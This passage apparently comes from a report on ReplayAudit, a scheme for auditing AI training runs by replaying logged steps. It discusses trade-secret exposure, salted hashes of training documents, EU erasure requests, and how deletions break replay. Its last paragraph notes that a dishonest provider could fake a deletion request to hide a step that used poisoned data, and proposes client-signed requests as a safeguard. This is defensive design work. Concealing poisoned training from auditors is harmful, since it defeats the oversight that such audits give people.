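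Audits can expose trade secrets too. In *ReplayAudit*, the auditor sees the reported loss and update size for every step, along with the data and checkpoints needed for the replay. Because the replay starts from an earlier checkpoint, the auditor also sees data from steps they didn't pick. When companies only need to link their records, Ojewale and colleagues suggest sharing a signed reference to a log entry, with the model's version and hash, and keeping the full entry private.

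Hashes can also reveal more than people expect. If a developer publishes the hash of every training document, a publisher can hash its own articles and look for them in the list. Someone could find a phone number in a similar way, by hashing every possible ten-digit number, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random number to each document before hashing it:

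hash = H(random number ‖ document)

*ReplayAudit*'s design adds a random number to each training record. Nobody can test a guess about a record's contents without that number, so the developer has to keep it secret. The prototype used publicly known numbers, so it didn't hide anything.

The random numbers also help with requests to delete personal data. Under EU data protection law, people can often require a company to erase information about them. The European Data Protection Board warned in its 2025 guidelines on blockchains that a hash of personal data may itself count as personal data. If the developer deletes both the document and its random number, the old hash can stay in the log, and nobody can use it to work out or confirm what the document contained. Each document needs its own random number, because deleting a shared one would make the other documents impossible to check.

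Deletion can still interfere with an audit. Once a document is gone, nobody can replay the step that used it, and *ReplayAudit* treats a missing batch as a failure. An honest provider could therefore fail an audit because it deleted data as the law required. The client could run the audit before the provider deletes the data, but companies normally have only a month to respond to a deletion request. Alternatively, the auditor could accept a logged deletion request as a reason to skip a step. A dishonest provider might then invent a request to hide a step that used poisoned data, so the auditor should accept only requests that the client has signed.
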